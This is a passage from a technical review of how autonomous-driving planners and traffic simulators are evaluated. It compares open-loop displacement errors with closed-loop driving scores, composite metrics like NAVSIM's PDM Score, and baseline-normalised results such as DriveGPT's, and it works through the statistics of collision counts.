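The measure shows differences between planners that the other two scores don't. Ego-MLP has the same collision rate as UniAD and a smaller distance error, but it hits the road edge almost twice as often. The contrast is stronger with UniAD without ego motion, which has three times the distance error of Ego-MLP but hits the road edge about a third less often. This version of UniAD probably gets the speed wrong more often than the direction, and an error along the lane doesn't bring the car closer to the road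 edge.

Camera input alone doesn't ensure a low curb collision rate. Li and colleagues also built a simple camera-based planner, BEV-Planner, that learned only from recorded paths, without maps or labelled objects. It had a smaller distance error than UniAD without ego motion, 0.55 metres against 1.03. But its curb collision rate was 4.26%, worse than Ego-MLP's, so copying human paths evidently hadn't taught it where the road ends.

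Li and colleagues acknowledge that cars can drive across some of the boundaries marked in nuScenes, and that the human drivers sometimes did. They consider the rate reliable over many plans, but not for judging a single plan.

### What researchers use now

The nuScenes test remained in use despite this criticism, and *TAD E2E* (2025) describes nuScenes as the most widely used dataset for open-loop testing of end-to-end systems on real recordings. Tang and colleagues also use it as their main test, but add several others. They report results on turns separately, and VAD's average error was 0.91 metres on turns, compared with 0.61 metres over all scenes. They also include the false-speed test, the NAVSIM benchmark and closed-loop driving in a simulator.

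In *CoC-VLA*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report an ADE of 1.44 metres and a collision rate of 1.58% for planning on a dataset derived from nuScenes. Their results table omits the horizon and the averaging convention. The comparison with other models in the table may be sound, but readers can't tell whether 1.44 metres is better or worse than the figures in other papers.

UniAD's reported average error varies widely between papers. It is 1.03 metres in the table by Mao and colleagues, 0.73 in the one by Tang and colleagues, and 0.66 for the officially released model as tested by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues obtained 0.46 metres when they also fed the ego vehicle's motion into the planning module, and 1.03 when they removed that motion data from the model entirely. The two values of 1.03 match only by coincidence, since they come from different versions of the system and different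 conventions.

Several planners from 2026 use other data. AD-Memo uses recordings from Nvidia and adds measures of specific behaviour at all-way stops, such as how often the agent rolls through without stopping. Cho and colleagues also use Nvidia recordings. They report separate results for ordinary, unusual and high-risk situations, as well as closed-loop tests in 913 simulated scenes. DriveAnchor reports closed-loop scores on nuPlan for the one path the planner executes.

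Another approach is to have people rate plans. In Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, human raters score several possible trajectories for the same situation, and the benchmark compares a model's plan with the rated trajectories as well as with the recorded one. Suppose a van is blocking the lane and the human driver waited behind it. Raters might give high marks to waiting and to passing slowly, and a low mark to passing at full speed. Distance from the recorded trajectory would penalise passing slowly too, even though the raters considered it a good plan.

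Ratings account for the fact that the human driver's path is only one acceptable answer, but they require human labels, which recordings had made unnecessary. Raters can also judge only the trajectories they see. If a model produces a plan unlike any of them, such as reversing to let the van out, the benchmark has no rating for it and must use some rule based on its distance from the rated trajectories.

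## Do better scores go with better driving in simulation?

Displacement error is a poor guide to which of several differently designed models will drive best in simulation. When developers scale up a single model without changing its design, displacement error and simulated failures tend to fall together. Composite scores, which combine checks for collisions, road departures and progress, seem to predict driving performance better than displacement error does, but the main evidence for this comes from only eight methods.

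### How small errors compound

Suppose a model steers a car in steps of 0.1 seconds and adds a sideways error of 1 centimetre at every step. If e is the car's distance from the recorded path, then

e(next) = a × e(now) + 1 cm

The factor a describes how the model responds when the car is already off the path. If the car starts on the path, its distance after 8 seconds is:

| a | Response to a deviation | Distance after 8 s |
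|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Corrects a tenth of it at each step | 10 cm |
| 1 | Ignores it | 80 cm |
| 1.05 | Makes it 5% larger at each step | 9.7 m |

An open-loop test of single steps always starts from the recorded path, where e is zero. All three models therefore have the same error of 1 centimetre, and the test can't measure a. Recordings also contain few examples of such corrections. Researchers call this mismatch between training and driving covariate shift.

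*BehaviorGPT* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a model that simulates all the road users in a scene. A version that predicted only the next 0.1 seconds could achieve a low training loss by copying the last movement. Over a whole simulation, its best of 32 attempts was 2.38 metres off on average. A version that predicted a full second at a time reduced this to 1.52 metres. It also made 8 decisions in 8 seconds instead of 80, which gave errors fewer chances to build up. However, the model did best when it chose a new movement twice per second, so deciding less often isn't always better. Even in the final version, a car sometimes drifted gradually off the road.

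Timing errors can compound too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the example of a planner that is slightly too slow. It loses about 2% of its progress over 4 seconds, which hardly matters, but on a long route it may miss a green light, wait through the red phase and eventually run out of time. They call this the snowball effect and offer it as a plausible explanation, but they did not test it directly.

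### Distance errors across different models

The first systematic negative result came from nuPlan, a benchmark with more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving and its own simulator. nuPlan scores each simulated drive from 0 to 1. Progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision contribute to the score, but an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area sets it to zero.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between planners' displacement errors and how well they drove in this simulator. In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the top-ranked method in the open-loop test drove poorly in closed loop. According to Wang and colleagues, Dauner and colleagues attributed the gap to compounding errors, covariate shift and recorded road users who don't react.

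Wang and colleagues, who work at Bosch, looked for the same pattern in newer systems. They collected published results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the average over all routes of

percentage of the route completed × penalty factors

Each violation adds a factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. For seven methods, the results were:

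| Method | Displacement error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.6 |

UniAD has the smallest error and the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt's error is 26% larger, but its driving score is 75% higher.

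Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two columns. A value of −1 would mean a smaller error always went with better driving, and 0 would mean no relationship. The p-value is 0.43, so a correlation at least this strong would appear 43% of the time if the two were unrelated.

The published values give an even weaker rank correlation of −0.14. It is negative because of TCP, which ranks last in both columns. Among the other six methods the correlation is +0.37, so larger errors go with slightly better driving.

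Seven methods are too few to prove that no relationship exists, because the rank correlation would have to reach about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. But the table shows that displacement error can badly misrank particular pairs of methods, which makes it unsafe for choosing between them.

### NAVSIM's composite score

NAVSIM is meant to be as fast as an open-loop test while scoring events that matter on a road. A model receives one moment from a real recording and returns a plan for the next 4 seconds. A program then moves the ego vehicle along that plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The model gets no new observations, so it can't correct its mistakes or make them worse.

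The benchmark's main score, the PDM Score, is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

- NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and DAC for drivable area compliance. If either is zero, the whole score is zero.
- TTC is based on the time to collision and penalises plans that come close to a crash.
- C measures comfort.
- EP, or ego progress, measures how far the car gets along its route.

A plan with an EP of 0.8 and full marks on everything else scores 11/12, or 0.92. If it made no progress (an EP of 0), it would still score 7/12, or 0.58. On Bench2Drive, a car that never moves scores zero because it completes none of the route.

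Wang and colleagues found eight methods with complete results on both benchmarks:

| Method | NC | DAC | EP | PDM Score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
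| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the PDM Score and the driving score is 0.90, with a p-value of 0.002. Among the components, progress has the highest correlation at 0.83, followed by drivable area compliance at 0.71, time to collision at 0.59 and collision avoidance at 0.45.

These correlations don't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. Seven of the eight methods have an NC between 97.8 and 98.6, so NC barely separates them. The eighth, SafeDrive, has the best NC but only the fifth-best driving score. Leaving out that one method raises the correlation for NC from 0.45 to 0.67, so the results can't settle which component matters most.

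The sample is also too small to tell good formulas from slightly worse ones. A 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying only NC, DAC and EP gives the same 0.90, and so does DAC × EP. Comfort can't affect the order, because all eight methods score at least 99.9 on it.

They attribute SafeDrive's low driving score to caution, which they say leads to timeouts and penalties for slow driving. Their own data fit this explanation poorly. The version of Bench2Drive results used for these eight methods reports slow driving separately instead of subtracting it from the driving score. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both score higher on Bench2Drive. It beats them on every other NAVSIM component too, so no formula that rewards each component could rank the three in their Bench2Drive order.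 Chance may explain part of the discrepancy, since repeated Bench2Drive runs of one model differ by about 5 points and SafeDrive is only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

The methods differ in much more than their planning. Some use larger image networks, and some use lidar as well as cameras. Newer methods also tend to be better at everything, which would produce a correlation between almost any two sensible scores.

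The correlations of −0.36 and 0.90 aren't directly comparable either, because they come from mostly different methods and different versions of the driving score. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both tables. The PDM Score ranks these three in the same order as their driving scores, while displacement error ranks them in the reverse order. With only three methods, this is weak evidence in favour of the composite score.

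### Eighty-two versions of one model

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gets a larger sample by testing 82 versions of TransFuser, a network that drives from camera images and lidar. The versions differed in the image network, the sensors and the length of training. Some also had 10% to 30% of the network switched off at random during driving. The models drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 kilometres, and received a driving score similar to Bench2Drive's.

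Aich and colleagues then measured how closely each open-loop error followed the driving score, using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and treating a smaller error as better:

| Open-loop metric | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Whether the model steers left, straight or right as the recorded driver did | 0.22 |
| How often steering is off by more than 10% of the recorded value | 0.56 |
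| Best existing metric | about 0.61 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 |

An earlier study recommended the first two metrics, but it used simpler towns and checked only whether the car reached its destination. The best existing metric has a correlation of 0.61, so it accounts for only about 37% of the variation in driving scores. Final displacement error correlated more strongly with driving scores than the two steering metrics did. The correlation for NAVSIM's PDM Score was also clearly lower than 0.69, so the 0.90 from the Bosch study may not hold everywhere.

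They proposed the uncertainty-weighted error themselves. They run the network several times with different parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. Errors count for more where the outputs vary more, on the theory that a model is most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations. When they measured the variation between separately trained networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80.

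The advantage of 0.69 over 0.61 is less certain than it looks. Many of the 82 versions are snapshots from the same training run, so they aren't independent. The new metric also combines several errors using optimised weights. If the researchers optimised those weights on the same 82 versions, the 0.69 is too high.

Aich and colleagues also tested small vehicles in the real world. In short staged scenes, such as a stop at a traffic light, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with every measure of driving. On longer routes across a pedestrian plaza, a plain average of steering and throttle errors correlated more strongly with the driving score.

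### The same forecasts with different planners

The models discussed so far choose the ego vehicle's path. A model that forecasts other road users affects the car's driving only through a planner, so the benefit of an accurate forecast may depend on the planner. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Closing the Loop* by pairing several prediction models with two planners in the nuPlan simulator. The simpler planner considers only the most probable forecast for each road user. The contingency planner considers several forecasts and keeps a separate plan for each, but chooses first movements that suit all of them.

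They also built reduced versions of three well-known models, with 50% to 86% fewer parameters. The "perfect forecast" in the table is the recorded future of the other road users, who followed it exactly because the simulator used log replay.

| Prediction model | minADE on its own benchmark data | Driving score, simple planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
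| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer, reduced | 0.53 m | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR, reduced | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBot, reduced | 1.20 m | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23 m or more | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The reduced MTR ranks fifth of the six learned models on minADE, but the contingency planner drove best when using its forecasts. With the simple planner, forecasts from basic motion rules tied for the best score among the imperfect forecasts but also led to the most collisions.

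The choice of planner mattered more than the choice among the learned models. With perfect forecasts, switching to the contingency planner raised the score by 0.135, while the six learned models differed by only 0.060 when paired with that planner. The simple planner caused collisions in 12% of scenes even with perfect forecasts, so better forecasting could not have prevented them.

Some of the remaining differences may come from how much a model's forecasts change from one step to the next. Open-loop benchmarks don't measure this because they score one forecast per road user, whereas a car makes a new forecast many times per second. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far each forecast's endpoint moved between steps, relative to the road user's speed. By this measure, AutoBot's forecasts changed about twice as much as those of the larger models. If the most probable forecast keeps switching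 between "will turn" and "will go straight", a planner that uses only that forecast keeps changing its plan, and the car drives jerkily. This may be why AutoBot did so badly with the simple planner.

The test used only 50 scenes, chosen because the ego vehicle and another road user reached the same point at nearly the same time. With the contingency planner, the ego vehicle collided in four scenes (8%) when using the full MTR and in one (2%) when using the reduced MTR. This doesn't establish that the smaller model is safer, but it suggests that an improvement of a few centimetres in minADE is a weak reason to prefer a larger one. Only 8 centimetres separated the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard.

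### More compute and fewer failures

The main opposing evidence comes from Waymo. Baniodeh and colleagues found that loss and minADE fell together as they scaled up one design, and they also tested whether the larger models drove better. The models had between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, and the larger ones were trained on more data.

1. They gave each model a short additional training, all with the same amount of computation, so that it would plan only for the ego vehicle and follow a given route.
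2. At every step of a 30-second simulation, the model generated 128 possible trajectories. A selection rule picked one that was close to the others on average, with a bonus for making progress.
3. The car followed that trajectory for 0.1 seconds, and then the model planned again. Some of the other road users replayed their recorded movements, while others were learned models that could react.
4. The researchers adjusted the progress bonus for each model until all of them were about equally assertive.

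A simulation counted as a failure if the car collided or progressed much more or much less than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as computation increased, and Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be "a good proxy" for closed-loop performance. They fitted a power law to the decline, but caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish one.

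In two of the three kinds of failure, the model departs from what the human did. A model that safely overtakes a van can fail for progressing too far if the human driver waited behind it. Displacement error penalises the same difference, so minADE and this failure count will probably improve together to some extent, even if safety stays the same. The main result combines all three kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from collisions.

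Adjusting the assertiveness makes the comparison fairer, because a less assertive model could otherwise look worse than an equally capable, more assertive one. But it also removes a difference between models that may largely explain why open-loop and closed-loop rankings disagree elsewhere.

### Do the findings conflict?

For the most part, these studies answer different questions. Dauner and colleagues and the Bosch study asked whether an open-loop score can rank models of different designs. Baniodeh and colleagues asked whether one design drives better as its open-loop score improves. Both the negative and the positive answer can be right, as an invented example shows:

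| | Small version | Medium version | Large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, minADE | 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 0.8 m |
| Design A, failures | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Design B, minADE | 0.9 m | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |
| Design B, failures | 14% | 12% | 10% |

Within each design, lower error always goes with fewer failures. Across all six models, the correlation is close to zero, because design B is more accurate but recovers less well from its mistakes.

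Baniodeh and colleagues explain the earlier negative results similarly. Those studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once, and any of these differences could change how an open-loop error affects driving.

Zhou and colleagues' tests of BehaviorGPT also support this reading. When they gave the model more training data, more layers or wider layers, its distance error and overall realism score both improved every time. Both scores came from closed-loop simulations, so the tests support the general pattern but don't show that it holds for open-loop testing in particular.

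In *Closing the Loop*, the reduced models drove about as well as the full versions despite larger errors in the table above. Those errors were measured on the datasets on which the models trained. On nuPlan recordings, which none of the models had seen in training, the full and reduced versions of MTR both had a minADE of 0.64 metres, and both versions of Wayformer had 0.57. For these two models, an open-loop test on nuPlan would have correctly predicted little difference in driving. Only AutoBot's two versions differed clearly on nuPlan, at 0.69 and 1.05 metres, although they drove about equally well.

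The results for the 82 versions of TransFuser are harder to reconcile with the Waymo result. These versions also share a basic design, yet the best existing metric had a correlation of only about 0.61 with driving performance. They differed in their sensors and image networks, and some had parts switched off, whereas Waymo's models differed only in scale. It is therefore unclear how much a developer can change a model before better open-loop scores stop reliably indicating better driving. The scores appear to stay reliable when the developer adds data and computation, but probably not when the training objective changes, since even the open-loop metrics can then disagree with one another.

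### What distance measures once a model is driving

Researchers also report ADE and FDE for closed-loop simulations, but there the metrics measure how similar the drive was to the human's, and a large value may be harmless. Suppose a simulated car leaves a traffic light 2 seconds later than the human driver did and then drives at the same 10 metres per second. It stays 20 metres behind for the rest of the simulation, even though it makes no driving errors.

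A small value can also hide dangerous driving. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, compared models that control every road user in a scene. One used behaviour cloning, which means that it learned to copy recorded actions and never practised in simulation. The others in this table trained by driving in simulation, where a second network rewarded them for behaving like real road users. The FDE is the distance from the recorded position at the end of a 10-second simulation, and the collision and off-track rates cover vehicles only:

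| Model | FDE, all road users | FDE, vehicles | Collisions | Off-track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7.75 m | 11.40 m | 14.7% | 10.5% |
| GraphAIRL | 7.79 m | 10.84 m | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| New model | 7.09 m | 9.69 m | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Behaviour cloning had about the same overall FDE as GraphAIRL, but its vehicles collided more than 20 times as often. The overall FDE makes behaviour cloning look better than it was at predicting vehicles, because 44% of the recorded trajectories belong to pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. It predicted their positions well, but so did simply assuming constant velocity. For vehicles alone, its FDE was 5% worse than GraphAIRL's. On a second dataset, with few pedestrians and cyclists, it had the worst FDE of all the learned models.

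The same experiments show that driving can become safer while FDE gets worse. Konstantinidis and colleagues varied how strongly training rewarded a simulated road user for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. At first, a stronger reward reduced both violations and FDE. Beyond a certain point, strengthening it further made driving slightly safer but less like the recordings, and FDE rose again.

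The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a contest for models that simulate traffic, doesn't use distance as its main score. Each entry simulates up to 128 road users for 8 seconds, 32 times per scene. The challenge then compares the simulations with the recording on nine features:

- Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, and their equivalents for turning.
- Three describe interactions: distance to other objects, collisions and time to collision.
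- Two describe the road: distance to its edge and whether the road user leaves it.

Each feature's score depends on how likely the recorded value is, given the spread of values in the simulations. If a car was travelling at 9 metres per second, the likelihood is high when most of the 32 simulations have it near that speed and low when only one does. A weighted average of the feature scores gives the realism score, which decides the ranking, and minADE is reported as additional information. One close simulation out of 32 is enough for a good minADE, while the realism score depends on all of them.

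The leading results from 2024 include several changes of order:

| Model | minADE | Realism | Collision feature | Off-road feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGPT | 1.41 m | 0.747 | 0.954 | 0.935 |
| VBD | 1.47 m | 0.720 | 0.934 | 0.879 |
| GUMP | 1.60 m | 0.743 | 0.940 | 0.903 |
| MVTE | 1.68 m | 0.730 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 1.88 m | 0.699 | 0.808 | 0.913 |

BehaviorGPT ranks first on both minADE and overall realism, although its accelerations were the least realistic of the five models. VBD ranks second on minADE but fourth on realism. TrafficBots V1.5 ranks last on both scores but second for staying on the road.

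Realism is still a measure of similarity to people, so it needs a separate measure of whether the car gets where it is going. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, use both. They trained a model to imitate drivers in Boston and then let copies of it practise on a map of Singapore, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. They call the method NOMAD. A drive succeeds if the car comes within 2 metres of its goal in 9 seconds. On recorded scenes from Singapore, the results were:

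| Model | Realism | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.615 | 19% |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 0.680 | 42% |
| NOMAD | 0.757 to 0.770 | 87% to 94% |
| Replayed human driving | 0.806 | 88% |

A car that never changes its velocity gets about three quarters of the realism score of replayed human driving, yet it reaches its goal less than a quarter as often. A gap of 0.08 in realism can therefore separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. The replay falls short of 100% success because the simulator introduces small errors when it converts the driving into a limited set of movements. Some versions of NOMAD reach their goals more often than the replay does while driving less like people. The difference is larger for a model trained in Singapore without first learning to imitate human drivers, which reached almost every goal but levelled off well below NOMAD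 in realism.

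## What is lost when results are published only as ratios to a baseline?

Some companies test driving models on private recordings and publish each score only as a ratio to a baseline model's score. These normalised metrics show whether a model improved and by what proportion, but not how often it still leaves the road or hits something. Readers also can't judge whether a small difference could be due to chance without the number of events used to calculate the ratio.

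For example, *DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) reports all its planning results as ratios. The paper studies how a driving model's plans improve with more training data and more parameters. The model, also called DriveGPT, is from Cruise, General Motors' former self-driving subsidiary.

### DriveGPT's planning results

DriveGPT generates a path one step at a time, much as a language model generates text. One part of the network summarises the map and the recent movements of road users. Another part then repeatedly picks an action from a finite list, and each action changes the car's velocity slightly:

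next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + action

If the action is zero, the car keeps its speed and direction.

The training data consist of 120 million segments of human driving, mostly in cities, from countries including the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Both the training data and the test set are private. Huang and colleagues call the test set "comprehensive" but don't give its size. For each test case, the model samples many paths and clusters them into six. The scores are minADE, minFDE, the miss rate, the share of trajectories that leave the road and the share that overlap another road user. Huang and colleagues divide each score by the baseline model's score, so the baseline always scores 1.000 and lower is better.

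One experiment kept the model at 26 million parameters and varied the amount of training data:

| Training segments | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Off-road rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million (baseline) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 21 million | 0.561 | 0.496 | 0.420 | 0.326 | 0.269 |
| 85 million | 0.496 | 0.441 | 0.332 | 0.238 | 0.217 |
| 120 million | 0.489 | 0.433 | 0.317 | 0.198 | 0.196 |

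The other used all 120 million segments and varied the size of the model:

| Parameters | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Off-road rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million (baseline) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 26 million | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.915 |
| 94 million | 0.937 | 0.925 | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| 163 million | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.815 | 0.817 |

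### What the ratios support

Every score in a column is divided by the same number, so the ratios preserve the order of the models and the percentage difference between any two of them, even if neither is the baseline. For example, going from 85 to 120 million segments lowered the off-road rate by 17% and the collision rate by 10%, but minADE by only 1.4%. A developer deciding whether to collect more data can use these figures without knowing the absolute rates.

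The percentages depend on how good the baseline is. Huang and colleagues trained the baseline on 2.2 million segments because Waymo's public dataset is about that size. But each planning model went through its training data only once, in batches of 2,048 examples, so the baseline received about 1,100 parameter updates and the model trained on all the data received about 59,000. A single pass is common in scaling studies, but a developer with only 2.2 million segments would normally make many passes. Huang and colleagues used 30 when they trained on the Waymo data. A baseline with more training would probably have had lower errors, and the ratios in the data experiment would then have been closer to 1.

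DriveGPT's public results show that the benefit can look much smaller against a stronger baseline. On Waymo's validation data, a version trained only on Waymo recordings had a minADE of 0.638 metres for vehicles. Training it first on the 120 million private segments lowered this to 0.631 metres, an improvement of about 1%. The private and public tests differ in several other ways, so this result doesn't contradict the 51% improvement in the planning test, and neither percentage is a general measure of the private data's value.

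### The same ratio at very different rates

A collision ratio of 0.196 could mean that the collision rate fell from 10% to 1.96% or from 0.1% to 0.0196%. Over 100,000 trajectories, the first improvement prevents about 8,040 collisions and the second about 80.

For DriveAnchor, Meituan's planner, Yan and colleagues used private data (10,000 scenarios with 2,398 candidate paths each) but published percentages. After fine-tuning, the share of candidates that hit a static obstacle or the road boundary in the first 4 seconds fell from 27.22% to 2.94%. The percentages show that more than a quarter of the original candidates were unusable and that about one in 34 still hit something after fine-tuning. The ratio alone, 0.108, would leave out both rates and might suggest that the planner had almost stopped colliding. Both percentages describe candidates before selection, so they aren't collision rates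 for the vehicle.

A ratio for one kind of event should also be reported with a measure of progress. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which describes a driving model that works from images and language, reports that reinforcement learning halved the off-road rate in simulation, from 24.0% to 12.0%, but the model's progress also fell, from 54.0% to 48.0%. DriveGPT's planning tables don't include progress, but its displacement errors fell along with its collisions, so the larger models can't have avoided collisions simply by planning to stand still.

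### Why ratios of different metrics aren't comparable

With all the training data, DriveGPT's collision rate fell to 0.196 of the baseline and its minADE to 0.489. Displacement error has a floor above zero, because no model can match an uncertain future exactly with six trajectories. The two ratios therefore don't establish that the data helped the model avoid collisions much more than it helped accuracy.

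Let f be the floor and r the model's error, both as shares of the baseline's error. The avoidable part of the error then has the ratio

(r − f) / (1 − f)

Suppose the baseline's minADE was 1 metre and the floor, the lowest error any model could reach, is 0.4 metres. The avoidable error then fell from 0.6 metres to 0.089 metres, a ratio of 0.15. By this measure, accuracy improved more than collision avoidance did, assuming that the collision rate can fall to zero. If the floor is 0.3 metres, the ratio is 0.27 and collision avoidance improved more. Huang and colleagues don't estimate the floor, so a reader can't tell which improved more.

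Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did estimate floors for a simple planner that drives from camera images. They trained it at Nvidia on between 16 and 8,192 hours of private recordings, with one predicted path and a 3-second horizon. They scaled each metric so that its highest value was 1 and fitted a curve of the form

score = floor + b × hours^c

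The last two columns of this table follow from their fitted curves:

| Metric | Fitted floor | Score at 8,192 hours ÷ score at 16 hours | The same ratio after subtracting the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDE | 0.543 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| ADE | 0.520 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Miss rate | 0.352 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The avoidable part of the miss rate and of both distance errors fell by 92% or 93%. The miss rate appears to improve far more than the distance errors mainly because of the floors.

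A fitted floor isn't necessarily a limit of the task. Naumann and colleagues' larger image network needed only about 3,000 hours to reach the FDE that their smaller one reached with 8,192. Baniodeh and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their loss curve, and they list several possible causes besides the real unpredictability of traffic, including that their model received only part of the information from the car's perception system.

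Event rates can have a floor too, because errors in the recordings produce some false collisions even when a human drive is replayed. If 0.6% of trajectories register a false collision whatever the model does, a real improvement in collision rate from 5% to 1% is measured as 5.6% to 1.6%, and the ratio is 0.29 instead of 0.20.

### Joining DriveGPT's two experiments

The 163-million-parameter model is better than the 26-million-parameter model trained on all the data, even though its collision ratio is higher (0.817 versus 0.196). The two ratios can't be compared directly because they have different baselines. The 0.817 comes from the size experiment, where the baseline of 1.000 is an 8-million-parameter model trained on all the data. The 0.196 comes from the data experiment, where the baseline is a 26-million-parameter model trained on little data.

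The 26-million-parameter model with 120 million segments appears in both tables, so it can link them. In the size experiment, the collision rate of the largest model is 0.817 / 0.915 = 0.893 times that of the 26-million-parameter model. In the units of the data experiment, its collision ratio is therefore

0.196 × 0.817 / 0.915 = 0.175

The same conversion works for the other models and metrics:

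| Parameters | Training segments | minADE | Off-road rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 2.2 million | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 26 million | 85 million | 0.496 | 0.238 | 0.217 |
| 8 million | 120 million | 0.513 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| 26 million | 120 million | 0.489 | 0.198 | 0.196 |
| 94 million | 120 million | 0.480 | 0.188 | 0.191 |
| 163 million | 120 million | 0.483 | 0.188 | 0.175 |

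The joined table shows that the 8-million-parameter model trained on all the data has almost the same off-road and collision rates as a model three times its size trained on 29% less data, a comparison that neither original table allows. Cruise used this smaller model to drive a real car, where it planned in under 50 milliseconds.

The conversion assumes that both tables report results from the same training run and the same test set. Huang and colleagues may have trained the 26-million-parameter model twice, and two runs of the same design can have slightly different collision rates. Any such difference would shift the converted values by the same proportion. If the assumption holds, one absolute collision rate for any of these models would be enough to convert the whole column to percentages.

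### How many collisions were there?

Huang and colleagues conclude that driving metrics keep improving in models with more than 94 million parameters, although the validation loss no longer does. Only the collision rate supports this. It fell from 0.890 to 0.817 between two models, while minFDE and the off-road rate stayed the same, and minADE and the miss rate became slightly worse.

Whether the fall could be due to chance depends on how many collisions the test contained. If collisions occur independently, a count of n has a standard deviation of about √n, and the difference between counts a and b has a standard deviation of about √(a + b). A difference of more than two standard deviations is unlikely to be due to chance.

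| Collisions by the 8-million-parameter baseline | By the 94-million model | By the 163-million model | Difference | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 82 | 7 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 890 | 817 | 73 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 8,900 | 8,170 | 730 | 131 |

The difference is well within chance if the baseline had 100 collisions, but more than five standard deviations if it had 10,000. It becomes distinguishable from chance at roughly 1,200. If 1% of the baseline's trajectories collide, a test needs about 20,000 cases with six trajectories each to produce that many collisions. If only 0.01% collide, it needs about 2 million cases.

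The evidence that more training data helps is much stronger. Even if the baseline in the data experiment had only 100 collisions, a fall to 20 would be about seven standard deviations.

In practice the counts aren't independent. The six trajectories for one case are often similar and tend to collide together, so 100 collisions may come from far fewer than 100 cases, which makes the result less certain. But both models are tested on the same cases, and the cases on which they agree don't affect the comparison. Suppose each case counts once, and the two models collide in 89 and 82 cases, 80 of which are the same. The comparison then depends on the nine cases in which only the first model collided and the two in which only the second did. If each model were equally likely to be the only one to collide, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is stronger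 than the totals suggest.

Readers can't tell from a net gain alone whether it could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues report that fine-tuning produced 215 net additional passes in 21,082 private closed-loop cases, a gain of 1%. If fine-tuning fixed 315 cases and broke 100, the gain would be more than ten standard deviations from zero. If it fixed 6,215 and broke 6,000, the gain would be just under two standard deviations from zero and could be due to chance.

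### Collisions per route or per kilometre

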